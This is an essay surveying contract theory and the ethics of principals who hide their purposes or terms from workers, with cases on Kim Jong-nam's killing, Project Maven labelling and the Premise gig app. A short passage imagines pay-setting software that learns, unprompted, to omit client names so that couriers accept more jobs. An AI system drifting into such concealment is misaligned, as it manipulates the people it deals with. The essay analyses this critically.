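These results depend on the lawyer being able to pause unnoticed and then resume work. If every pause ended the job, the firm could stay silent throughout, let the prize rise over time, and keep the whole benefit of his work.

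Ely and colleagues see something like a silent phase in professional partnerships. They cite the consultant David Maister, who observed in 1993 that partners often withhold performance information from junior staff to prolong their trial period. Maister advised against this because it can discourage the best junior staff. A proper test would check whether promotions cluster at the end of the silent phase and whether the people promoted earliest get the largest rewards, but Ely and colleagues don't run one.

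Ignorance can also make an agent cheaper to motivate. *Vague by Design* (2021) finds that workers who don't know how well their abilities suit the job are, on average, cheaper to motivate than workers who do. They would learn their ability from pay that closely tracked output, so the firm prefers to base pay on a noisier measure. The young lawyer is expensive to motivate because he may already have won the prize he is working for, but these workers don't have that worry.

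### Not saying which task will count

Bentham's examiners kept their questions secret so that candidates would study everything. Ederer and colleagues ask when keeping the terms of pay secret works in the same way, given that this secrecy exposes people to risk.

Suppose a delivery company wants its riders to both deliver parcels and collect returns. Half of them find deliveries easier and half find returns easier, but the company can't tell which riders are which. Each unit of effort is 25% more burdensome to a rider on his harder task. If the company pays the same rate for both tasks, each rider does only the one he finds easier.

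Paying more for the harder task doesn't solve this. A contract that pays generously for deliveries, to compensate riders who find them hard, is even more attractive to riders who find them easy, who will choose it and do only deliveries. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of contracts with known, fixed rates can get both kinds of rider to do both tasks.

So the company announces that it will toss a coin at the end of the month and pay 9 euros a unit for one task and nothing for the other. A rider who has done only deliveries now stands to lose everything on the toss. If he dislikes risk, he protects himself by doing some of each. The gap between his efforts on the two tasks is

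ln(1.25) / (9A),

where A measures how much he dislikes risk. The table compares the coin toss with a known rate of 4 euros for each task, which induces the same total effort once one counts the harder task at its higher cost.

| Pay rule | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known rate for both tasks | 4.0 | 0 |
| Coin toss, rider with A = 0.02 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
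| Coin toss, rider with A = 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

The company has to raise riders' basic pay to make up for the risk, or they would leave. Riders face risk from the toss and from measurement errors. The errors partly cancel out if both tasks count, but not if only one does. The company can lower the risk from measurement errors by giving the losing task some weight, but this makes riders' efforts less balanced.

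A known rate is better for the company if it already knows which task each rider finds easier, or if riders find both equally easy. It is also better if riders don't mind risk enough to spread their efforts, or if the company cares less about balance than they care about doing the easier task. The coin toss beats every menu of known rates in three settings, provided the company values balance enough:

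- Riders have only a slight preference between the tasks.
- Riders dislike risk strongly and the company measures their performance accurately.
- Measurement errors are small, or tend to push both results in the same direction, so that counting both tasks would hardly reduce the risk.

Near these limits, the company does almost as well as if it knew every rider's preference. But Ederer and colleagues compare only schemes in which pay ultimately rises in proportion to measured results. They note that a complicated enough contract with no secrets could match the coin toss at lower cost, though riders might struggle to understand it.

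### A true announcement that leaves something out

The riders know that the outcome depends on a coin toss, but employees may face a rule that the firm has already fixed and describes only in general terms. Haupt and Hitzig (2023), in *Opaque Contracts*, describe a firm with two divisions of equal size. Because of taxes and administration, each euro of bonus costs the firm four times as much in the first division as in the second. The firm could announce a separate bonus for each division. Or it could tell everyone that half of the staff will get a bonus of 1/4 for meeting their target and the other half a bonus of 2, without saying that the amount depends on the division.

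The announcement is true, and employees take it at face value. They all work equally hard, for a bonus they think is equally likely to be large or small. The firm then pays the small one where bonuses are expensive. Their example gives these results (the gains to employees follow from its formulas):

| | Separate announcements | One announcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bonus in the expensive division | 0.33 | 0.25 |
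| Bonus in the cheap division | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Effort in the expensive division | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Effort in the cheap division | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Average gain to an employee in the expensive division | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Average gain to an employee in the cheap division | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Firm's gain per employee | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Haupt and Hitzig give the firm's gain from separate announcements as about 0.55, but their formula comes to 0.577, so opacity helps the firm less than they suggest. (They also treat effort as the probability of meeting the target, which can't be 1.15. One can read it as the expected number of targets met.)

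Employees as a group gain from the vague announcement, but those in the expensive division work harder for a smaller bonus. Haupt and Hitzig find the same pattern when they apply the model to ride-hailing companies, which may hide how demand affects the pay for each ride. Hiding this raises drivers' welfare on average but can leave some worse off.

Risk aversion has opposite effects in the two models of opaque pay. The coin toss works because a risk-averse rider balances his tasks to reduce his risk. The firm's employees have only one task, so they can't do this, and they value an uncertain bonus less. As they become more risk-averse, the firm's advantage from opacity shrinks to zero.

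### Telling one agent more than another

A principal may also tell different agents different things about how he will decide. A single principal who makes all the decisions himself gains nothing from this, because public rules can achieve anything that private hints can. Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*, prove that when several principals compete for the same agents, private hints can achieve things that public rules can't.

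In Attar and colleagues' first example, one principal's gain is the other's loss. The agents can act together to hold a principal to her worst possible result. But if she privately tells only one agent how she will decide, his interests align with hers and he stops cooperating with the others. Attar and colleagues suggest that auctioneers may similarly benefit from telling only some bidders their reserve price, the lowest they will accept, as some auctioneers have begun to do.

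Their second example uses private messages as a code. Suppose the client has chosen either the bridge or the warehouse and sends each of two couriers a card. The first card is red or black at random. The second is the same colour if he has chosen the bridge and the other colour if he has chosen the warehouse. Each courier still thinks the two places equally likely after seeing her own card, so she cannot infer the goal, but anyone who sees both cards can. If both couriers report their colours to a second client, he can match his plans to the first client's, although neither courier knows what she is passing on. Attar and colleagues warn that manufacturers who sell through the same retailers could use such messages to collude without an explicit, illegal agreement.

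### Suspicious agents and broken promises

The schemes differ in who bears the cost and in what would undo them:

| What the principal withholds | Who bears the cost | If the agent suspects concealment | If the principal can't commit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The length of the task | The agent, who loses her gain from short tasks | Still works | Fails |
| Whether the agent has succeeded | The principal, through larger prizes | Still works | Fails |
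| Which of two tasks will count | The principal, through pay for risk | Still works | Can still work |
| Who will get which bonus | Employees where bonuses are expensive | Fails if they work out the rule | Fails if the firm can misstate the bonuses |
| A decision rule, from some agents | A rival principal, in the first example | Still works unless agents compare notes | Attar and colleagues assume full commitment |

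Most of these schemes work just as well when agents are suspicious, because the agents already know the principal is hiding something and have allowed for it. The courier, for example, starts a list knowing that it is probably long. Whether the scheme still wrongs her is an ethical question.

With the vague bonus announcement, by contrast, if employees realised that their bonus depends on their division, those in the expensive division would cut their effort to 0.50 and those in the cheap one would raise theirs to 1.41. The firm's gain would fall to 0.54, less than it gets by telling each division its bonus. Haupt and Hitzig defend their assumption that employees don't know the rule by pointing out that it could depend on region, remote work or many other things. That seems reasonable for a new employee, but less so after a few years in which one division has always done badly.

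The young lawyer might hear about his success from somebody else. If he finds out immediately half the time, the silent phase still lasts four months. The prize for succeeding during that phase drops from 6 to 5, but he also stops sooner, and the firm ends up worse off.

Broken promises are more dangerous. The client with the list of streets would like to give the go-ahead for every long list, not just a third of them. If the courier expected this, she would learn nothing from a go-ahead and would refuse every list. A courier who works for him regularly can check whether about a quarter of her lists turn out to be short, but one who takes a single job can't. The law firm is similarly tempted when the silent phase ends. The lawyer now takes silence to mean that he hasn't succeeded yet, so by breaking its word the firm could get months of extra work without raising the prize. A lawyer who expected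 this would demand the larger prize from the start.

The coin toss needs less trust. Ederer and colleagues get similar results if the company chooses the weights only after seeing how the riders have performed. The riders still don't know which task will count, so they have a reason to do both.

A weaker commitment is sometimes enough. If Liu's head of laboratory is at least as patient as the researcher, and silence doesn't discourage the researcher, her best policy is a single announcement at the start, so she doesn't need to commit to later disclosures. Kaya (2023), in *Paying with information*, studies a startup founder who keeps an agent by promising future pay and by gathering information about the project. According to Liu, this founder can commit to what the agent will learn in the current period, but not in later ones.

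Liu also suggests that a principal might make a promise credible by writing it into a contract, building a reputation, or using evidence that she can't hide once it exists. For example, the head of the laboratory can decide when to give the researcher a data set for a test run, but both of them will then see the result.

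## When paying for a hidden purpose is manipulation

In the hostile case that motivated Savas and colleagues, the agent would reject the principal's payments if it knew that they helped an enemy. The principal's offers are honest in that he pays what he promised and leaves the agent free to refuse, but he keeps quiet about his purpose because he expects the agent to refuse if he reveals it.

Suppose the courier's client is scouting a burglary. He pays her 3 euros to take Mill Lane and doesn't say why. He hasn't lied to her or withheld her money, so if he has wronged her, it must be in some other way. Philosophers who write about manipulation, usually understood as influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, disagree about what that wrong would be. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's 2018 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (revised March 2026), surveys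 their views. The answer matters partly because the client's main defence is that she agreed, and many people think that manipulation makes consent invalid.

### An open offer with a hidden backer

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. By this definition, the client does not at first appear to be manipulating Mill Lane. One of the paper's examples of legitimate persuasion is a car dealership manager who offers her sales team overtime pay. She openly changes their options and leaves the decision to them, as the client does with Mill Lane.

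But another of their examples counts against him. Smokers assume that health officials put graphic warnings on cigarette packets to discourage smoking. Suppose the alcohol lobby had actually bribed the officials to add them, hoping that people would drink instead. Susser and colleagues think that the influence would then be hidden, even though the warnings are visible, and that the public would rightly feel manipulated. People can't investigate the origin of every choice they face, so they rely on assumptions that are usually safe but that fail when an influence is hidden.

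A courier whose client gives no reason for an errand can probably safely assume that it is legal, but not that it has any particular purpose. Her assumption is false if the client is the burglar, but not if he is planning a surprise party. This test is harder to apply where people have no settled expectations. Someone who labels pictures online for strangers may have no idea who usually buys the labels, so it is unclear which assumption would be false if the buyer were military.

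Other philosophers focus on hidden intentions. *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* (Belohrad 2019) argues that manipulation always involves deception about the manipulator's intentions and is therefore presumptively immoral. Gregory Whitfield, whom Noggle also discusses, counts an act as manipulation if its methods obscure the manipulator's intentions and let him deny them. A client who gives a cover story meets both conditions. A client who says nothing about his purpose meets Whitfield's, but he meets Belohrad's only if making an ordinary-looking offer amounts to claiming an ordinary purpose.

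Noggle objects that nagging and peer pressure are manipulative even though everyone can see what the nagger wants. If so, manipulation doesn't require a hidden intention. But a hidden intention could still be enough to make an act manipulative, and the courier's case depends on whether it is.

### Tricks and pressure

In a 1996 paper, Noggle described manipulation as making someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, for example. The 3 euros is a real reason to take Mill Lane, but the courier falsely believes the errand is harmless. The client is more clearly responsible for that belief if he made up a story than if he kept quiet.

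The agent may not have a false belief. When one client in ten is harmful and she accepts 3 euros from any of them, she knows the odds and has allowed for them in her price. Similarly, a courier who knows that her list of streets is probably long hasn't been tricked, but she risks only her own time. A courier who accepts a one-in-ten chance of helping a burglar also risks a householder's property, and her consent can't make that acceptable.

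On Massimo Renzo's account, a manipulator uses a person's ability to act on reasons to make her fail to act on the reasons she has. The hostile principal in Savas and colleagues' example closely fits this account. He relies on the agent to compare its options accurately but leaves out the one fact that would have changed its choice. The surprise party gives the courier no reason to refuse, so her reasoning hasn't failed. Noggle worries that accounts of this kind leave it unclear which reasons count. For example, a courier who wouldn't mind helping a burglar has a moral reason to refuse but wouldn't act on it.

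Some philosophers instead treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The client's scheme applies very little pressure, since under the cheapest payments the courier loses only ε by turning down an offer. Real agents may need work so badly that even a modest offer is hard to refuse. A data worker writing in Tech Policy Press signed up for piecework on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in 2015, when they were recovering from health problems and urgently needed work from home, and later discovered that some of it had contributed to military intelligence.

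Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. If she is correct, we can ask whether the client infringed one of the courier's rights, such as a right not to be unknowingly exposed to arrest, without first defining manipulation. Her critics want her to show that every clear case of wrongful manipulation infringes a right that people have independent grounds to believe in.

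### Incentives as a form of power

In *Ethics and Incentives*, Grant (2006) argues that an incentive is a form of power as well as a trade, a way for some people to get others to do what they want. Seen only as a trade, it seems ethical as long as both sides agree to it, but Grant argues that one should judge it by its purpose, by whether the response is voluntary, and by its effect on the character of the people involved.

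The burglary scheme fails because of its purpose, and it would still fail if the client told the courier everything and doubled her pay. So part of what is wrong here may have nothing to do with secrecy. In the Russell Sage Foundation's *An Interview with Ruth Grant*, Grant reasons similarly about medical research. If a study involves painful procedures, she says, one should first ask whether the researcher ought to be doing it at all, and only then whether the payment is too tempting. But when the purpose is hidden, only the principal can ask whether it is acceptable, and he has an interest in the answer.

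Grant also thinks a voluntary response requires more than the ability to say no. She points out that mice in a maze have choices too. In a review that shares the title of Grant's book, *Strings Attached*, Garvey (2011) explains that Grant draws on Isaiah Berlin's distinction between merely having a choice and acting autonomously, which includes being able to explain one's choices by one's own ideas and purposes. The courier can explain that she took Mill Lane for 3 euros, but not what she was helping to do there.

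The effect on character is hard to judge from a single errand. Grant worries that people who are treated as if they seek incentives will come to seek them. A worker who never learns the purpose of any job may well stop wondering about it. Garvey questions whether Grant's standards fit together, since they come from quite different moral theories. Grant replies in effect that no single principle is enough, so when the standards conflict, people still have to decide between them case by case.

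### Must a buyer explain himself?

The opposing view is that the client owes the courier only her pay, since she is free to refuse the offer. People who sell rope or rent out vans don't normally ask what their customers want them for, and in a large economy most workers never learn what purposes their work serves. Buyers often have decent reasons for secrecy, as developers do when they fear holdouts. Noggle also reports the philosopher Sarah Buss's argument that manipulated people typically still make their own choices, and so keep their autonomy.

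One way to test this view is to ask whether the agent would have decided differently if she had known the purpose. Consider what the courier might do on learning four different secrets:

| What the client is hiding | What she would do if she knew | Her reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He is planning a surprise party for her boss | Ride as before | She has nothing against it |
| He will make a fortune from the errand | Ask for more | She could get a share |
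| He belongs to a religion she dislikes | Refuse | Prejudice |
| He is scouting a burglary | Refuse | She doesn't want to help a burglar |

Three of these secrets would change her decision, but only the burglary gives her a serious complaint. The rich client has denied her a better bargain, which buyers do all the time. The client whose religion she dislikes hardly owes her information that she would use to discriminate against him. So the test works only if we also ask whether she would have a good reason to change her mind, and answering that requires a moral judgement the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

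The answer also depends on how much the client pays her. Under the cheapest scheme she gains only ε, so if ε is a cent, she might refuse over something as minor as his supporting a rival football club. If he paid her 50 euros more than the errand cost her, only a strong objection would stop her. A stingy client is therefore more likely to fail the test than a generous one with the same purpose. It would be better to ask whether she would still refuse at several times the price, though that test would miss people who have real objections and badly need the money.

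Another approach is to ask why the client keeps quiet. The hostile principal does so because the agent would refuse for good reasons, which is a fairly clear sign of manipulation. The party planner and the developer have other motives. But motives are hard to prove, and a company that never tells its workers who the client is may not have considered their objections.

### The prank show in Kuala Lumpur

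On 13 February 2017, Kim Jong-nam, the estranged half-brother of North Korea's leader, was about to check in for a flight at Kuala Lumpur's airport when someone smeared the nerve agent VX on his face. He died within two hours. Prosecutors charged Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, and Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, with his murder. Both women said they had thought they were taking part in a prank for a television show.

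After her release, Siti told the South China Morning Post that a taxi driver had approached her that January about a part in a reality show. A man who called himself James and claimed to be a Japanese producer paid her 400 ringgit (about 100 US dollars) to smear lotion on three strangers in a shopping mall, which took her 15 minutes. She earned 20 ringgit per customer as a masseuse.

This is her own account, but some of the court evidence supports it. According to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea Paid Kim Murder Suspect for Pranks, Malaysian Investigator Testifies*, the lead investigator agreed under cross-examination that she had received 400 ringgit for pranks at a mall. The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Jong-Nam case* reports that he also confirmed she had told the police about further baby-oil pranks at the capital's airports on 3, 7 and 11 February, for 100 to 200 dollars each.

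She had some reason to suspect a hidden purpose, but the warning signs had innocent explanations. She says she had doubts and raised them with James, who told her the work was for a big Japanese company and that such shows were popular in Japan. The pay was suspiciously good, but a television producer might well pay that much. The earlier pranks were also real evidence that the work was harmless, since her targets had walked away puzzled and unhurt. The rehearsals made the last job look like all the others. Her second handler did tell her to get away quickly this time, but he said the target was an arrogant company boss who might lose his temper. She admits she was thinking only about the money.

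In August 2018 the judge, Azmi Ariffin, ordered both women to enter their defence. He said the prank story hadn't persuaded him (Euronews, *Trial to proceed for women accused of assassinating Kim Jong Un's brother*, 2018). He inferred an intention to kill from the targeting of Kim's eyes and from the women's rush to separate washrooms, which he took as an attempt to wash off the poison. Siti's lawyer says they washed because their hands were oily. The women's rush to the washrooms, like the courier's ride along Canal Street, is consistent with more than one purpose.

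In March 2019 prosecutors withdrew the charge against Siti without giving a reason, and DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial* notes that this was not an acquittal. Huong then pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of causing hurt by dangerous means. According to The Sun (Malaysia), the judge sentenced her to three years and four months from the date of her arrest, and she left prison that May. No court finally ruled on whether the women believed the show was real.

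If they did, this was manipulation on almost any account, because their recruiters lied about the show, the lotion and themselves. Those lies make it a poor guide to cases where the principal says nothing.

### Labelling images for the Pentagon

Google's work with CrowdFlower, a labelling company later called Figure Eight, is a better example of silence. In October 2017, according to emails obtained by The Intercept (2019), Google sent the company raw satellite images with instructions for labelling them. The labels were for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse surveillance imagery. Its designers wanted officials to be able to click on a building to see everything associated with it. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, taught the software to recognise objects.

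AI Business (2019) reports that Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military, and called this common practice in the industry. The workers could see the images, so some may have suspected a military use. But labelled pictures of buildings and roads are also useful for making maps or planning traffic, and nothing in a satellite image identifies the customer.

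Knowing the purpose might have changed the crowd workers' decision. Many of Google's own employees objected after they learned about the project. According to Gizmodo, Google backed away from Pentagon contracts that its executives had hoped would be worth up to 346 million dollars, largely because of the employees' revolt. A smaller share of the crowd workers might have refused, since they were generally poorer and had less support, but they didn't get the chance to decide.

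Whether Figure Eight manipulated its workers depends on how much intention manipulation requires. Susser and colleagues think the manipulator must intend to hide his influence. A company that withholds every client's name out of habit might say it was protecting its clients, not steering its workers. Michael Klenk, another philosopher in Noggle's survey, thinks a manipulator need only influence people without caring whether his method reveals the reasons they have for doing what he wants. That description fits a company that has never considered whether its workers might object to a project.

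Not knowing the purpose can also put a worker in danger. In 2019 Premise, the app company that had pitched its services to US special forces, offered people in Ukraine small payments to photograph fields around Odessa and Kyiv. The pictures were for a research project funded by the US Defense Department. One field was next to a military checkpoint, and armed soldiers chased the contributor away. Slashdot's *Gig App Gathering Data for US Military, Others Prompts Safety Concerns*, which reproduces part of a *Wall Street Journal* story, adds that Premise says it deleted the task as soon as it learned of the checkpoint.

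By 2022, Premise's Ukrainian contributors were being accused of being Russian agents who helped target strikes, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The company replied that contributors gather publicly accessible data and that it discloses it may sell this data. Someone photographing a field can't properly weigh these risks without knowing that an army may want the picture.

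### When software sets the offers

Intention is even harder to find when an algorithm chooses the influence. Noggle imagines software that tests notifications and layouts on a platform's users and keeps whichever produce more of some behaviour. It may end up using methods that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. One could say that manipulation needs no intention, that the software manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its designers are at fault for not taking enough care.

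Software that sets payments could develop in the same way. Suppose a delivery app learns by trial and error that couriers accept more jobs when it leaves out the client's name. It would then leave names out even though nobody had decided to conceal anything. This isn't manipulation on Susser and colleagues' account, at least until someone at the company notices the pattern and keeps it, but on Klenk's it may be manipulation from the start.

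The European Union's AI Act avoids part of this problem. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if the techniques appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The distortion can be the technique's objective or its effect. An app that unwittingly sent couriers to scout for burglars might meet the conditions about changed decisions and harm, but it is less clear that leaving out a client's purpose is a deceptive technique.

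### Naming the beneficiary

The most direct remedy is to tell agents whom their work will benefit. This is more useful than describing the task in detail, since an agent can know every step and still not know whom the work serves.

Disclosure would remove developers' protection against holdouts and reveal companies' unreleased products to anyone who signed up to work on them. Principals can also comply while revealing little. Premise's privacy policy mentions that some clients may be governments, but users don't learn which client ordered a task, according to Law in Action's *How to Spy on Your Own Country for $1.25 per day*. Naming the type of client for each task, such as "military" or "advertising", would give many people with objections enough information while revealing less than the client's name.

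Letting workers talk to one another might be easier still. Another article in Tech Policy Press explains that data work platforms often make workers sign agreements not to discuss their tasks elsewhere. Each worker sees only a fragment of the project, and these agreements stop them from putting the fragments together. Without the agreements, workers could sometimes infer the purpose even if the client never disclosed it. The client would lose some confidentiality, since competitors could collect the fragments too.

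### A right to ask

An alternative rule would require principals to answer honestly when an agent asks about their purpose. This would cause less trouble than disclosing everything, because agents who don't care wouldn't ask. But the people who most need the work may be afraid to ask in case they lose the next job. The party planner would also have to choose between spoiling his surprise and declining to answer, which might make the agent suspect him of planning a burglary.

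A right to ask is worth little without a penalty for lying. Siti asked, and James lied to her. But asking still forces a dishonest principal to lie, which is usually easier to prove and punish than silence.

### Making the principal pay

The law could also leave purposes secret and make principals pay for the harm that their secrecy causes. In the example with one harmful client in ten, an errand costs the courier 2 euros in effort, and a harmful purpose costs her another 10. Suppose a harmful client has to pay her those 10 euros afterwards. She can then accept 2 euros from anyone:

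| Rule | A harmless client pays | A harmful client expects to pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No liability | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| He always compensates her for the 10 euros | 2.00 | 12.00 |
| He compensates her one time in four | 2.75 | 5.25 |

If the courier is certain to be compensated, both kinds of client pay exactly what they would if every client disclosed his purpose, and the party planner keeps his surprise. A harmful client who values the errand at 8 euros gives it up. If the courier is compensated only one time in four, that client goes ahead, and the damages would have to rise to 40 euros to deter him as strongly as before.

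Liability also has drawbacks. Someone has to establish the client's purpose, and mistakes would make harmless clients liable. Money does little for workers who blame themselves for what they helped to do. The table leaves out the householder, whose losses the burglar would have to cover too.

Criminal law has a version of this remedy. In common-law countries, someone who gets an unwitting person to carry out a crime is generally treated as having committed it himself, and the unwitting person is innocent. Courts therefore have to find out what the agent knew. If ignorance were always a complete defence, agents would have a good reason not to ask questions, so courts may treat someone who deliberately avoided the truth as if she had known it.

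None of this helps if the principal is out of reach. Four North Korean suspects left Malaysia on the morning of Kim's death, and the Lowy Institute notes that Malaysia has faced accusations of letting the real assassins go while two innocent women took the blame. A state could also make intermediaries liable, so that a platform or recruiter would have to check its clients or pay for the harm they did. Harmless clients would bear some of the cost of the checks, and a recruiter like the taxi driver who approached Siti probably couldn't check a client or afford to pay for the harm.
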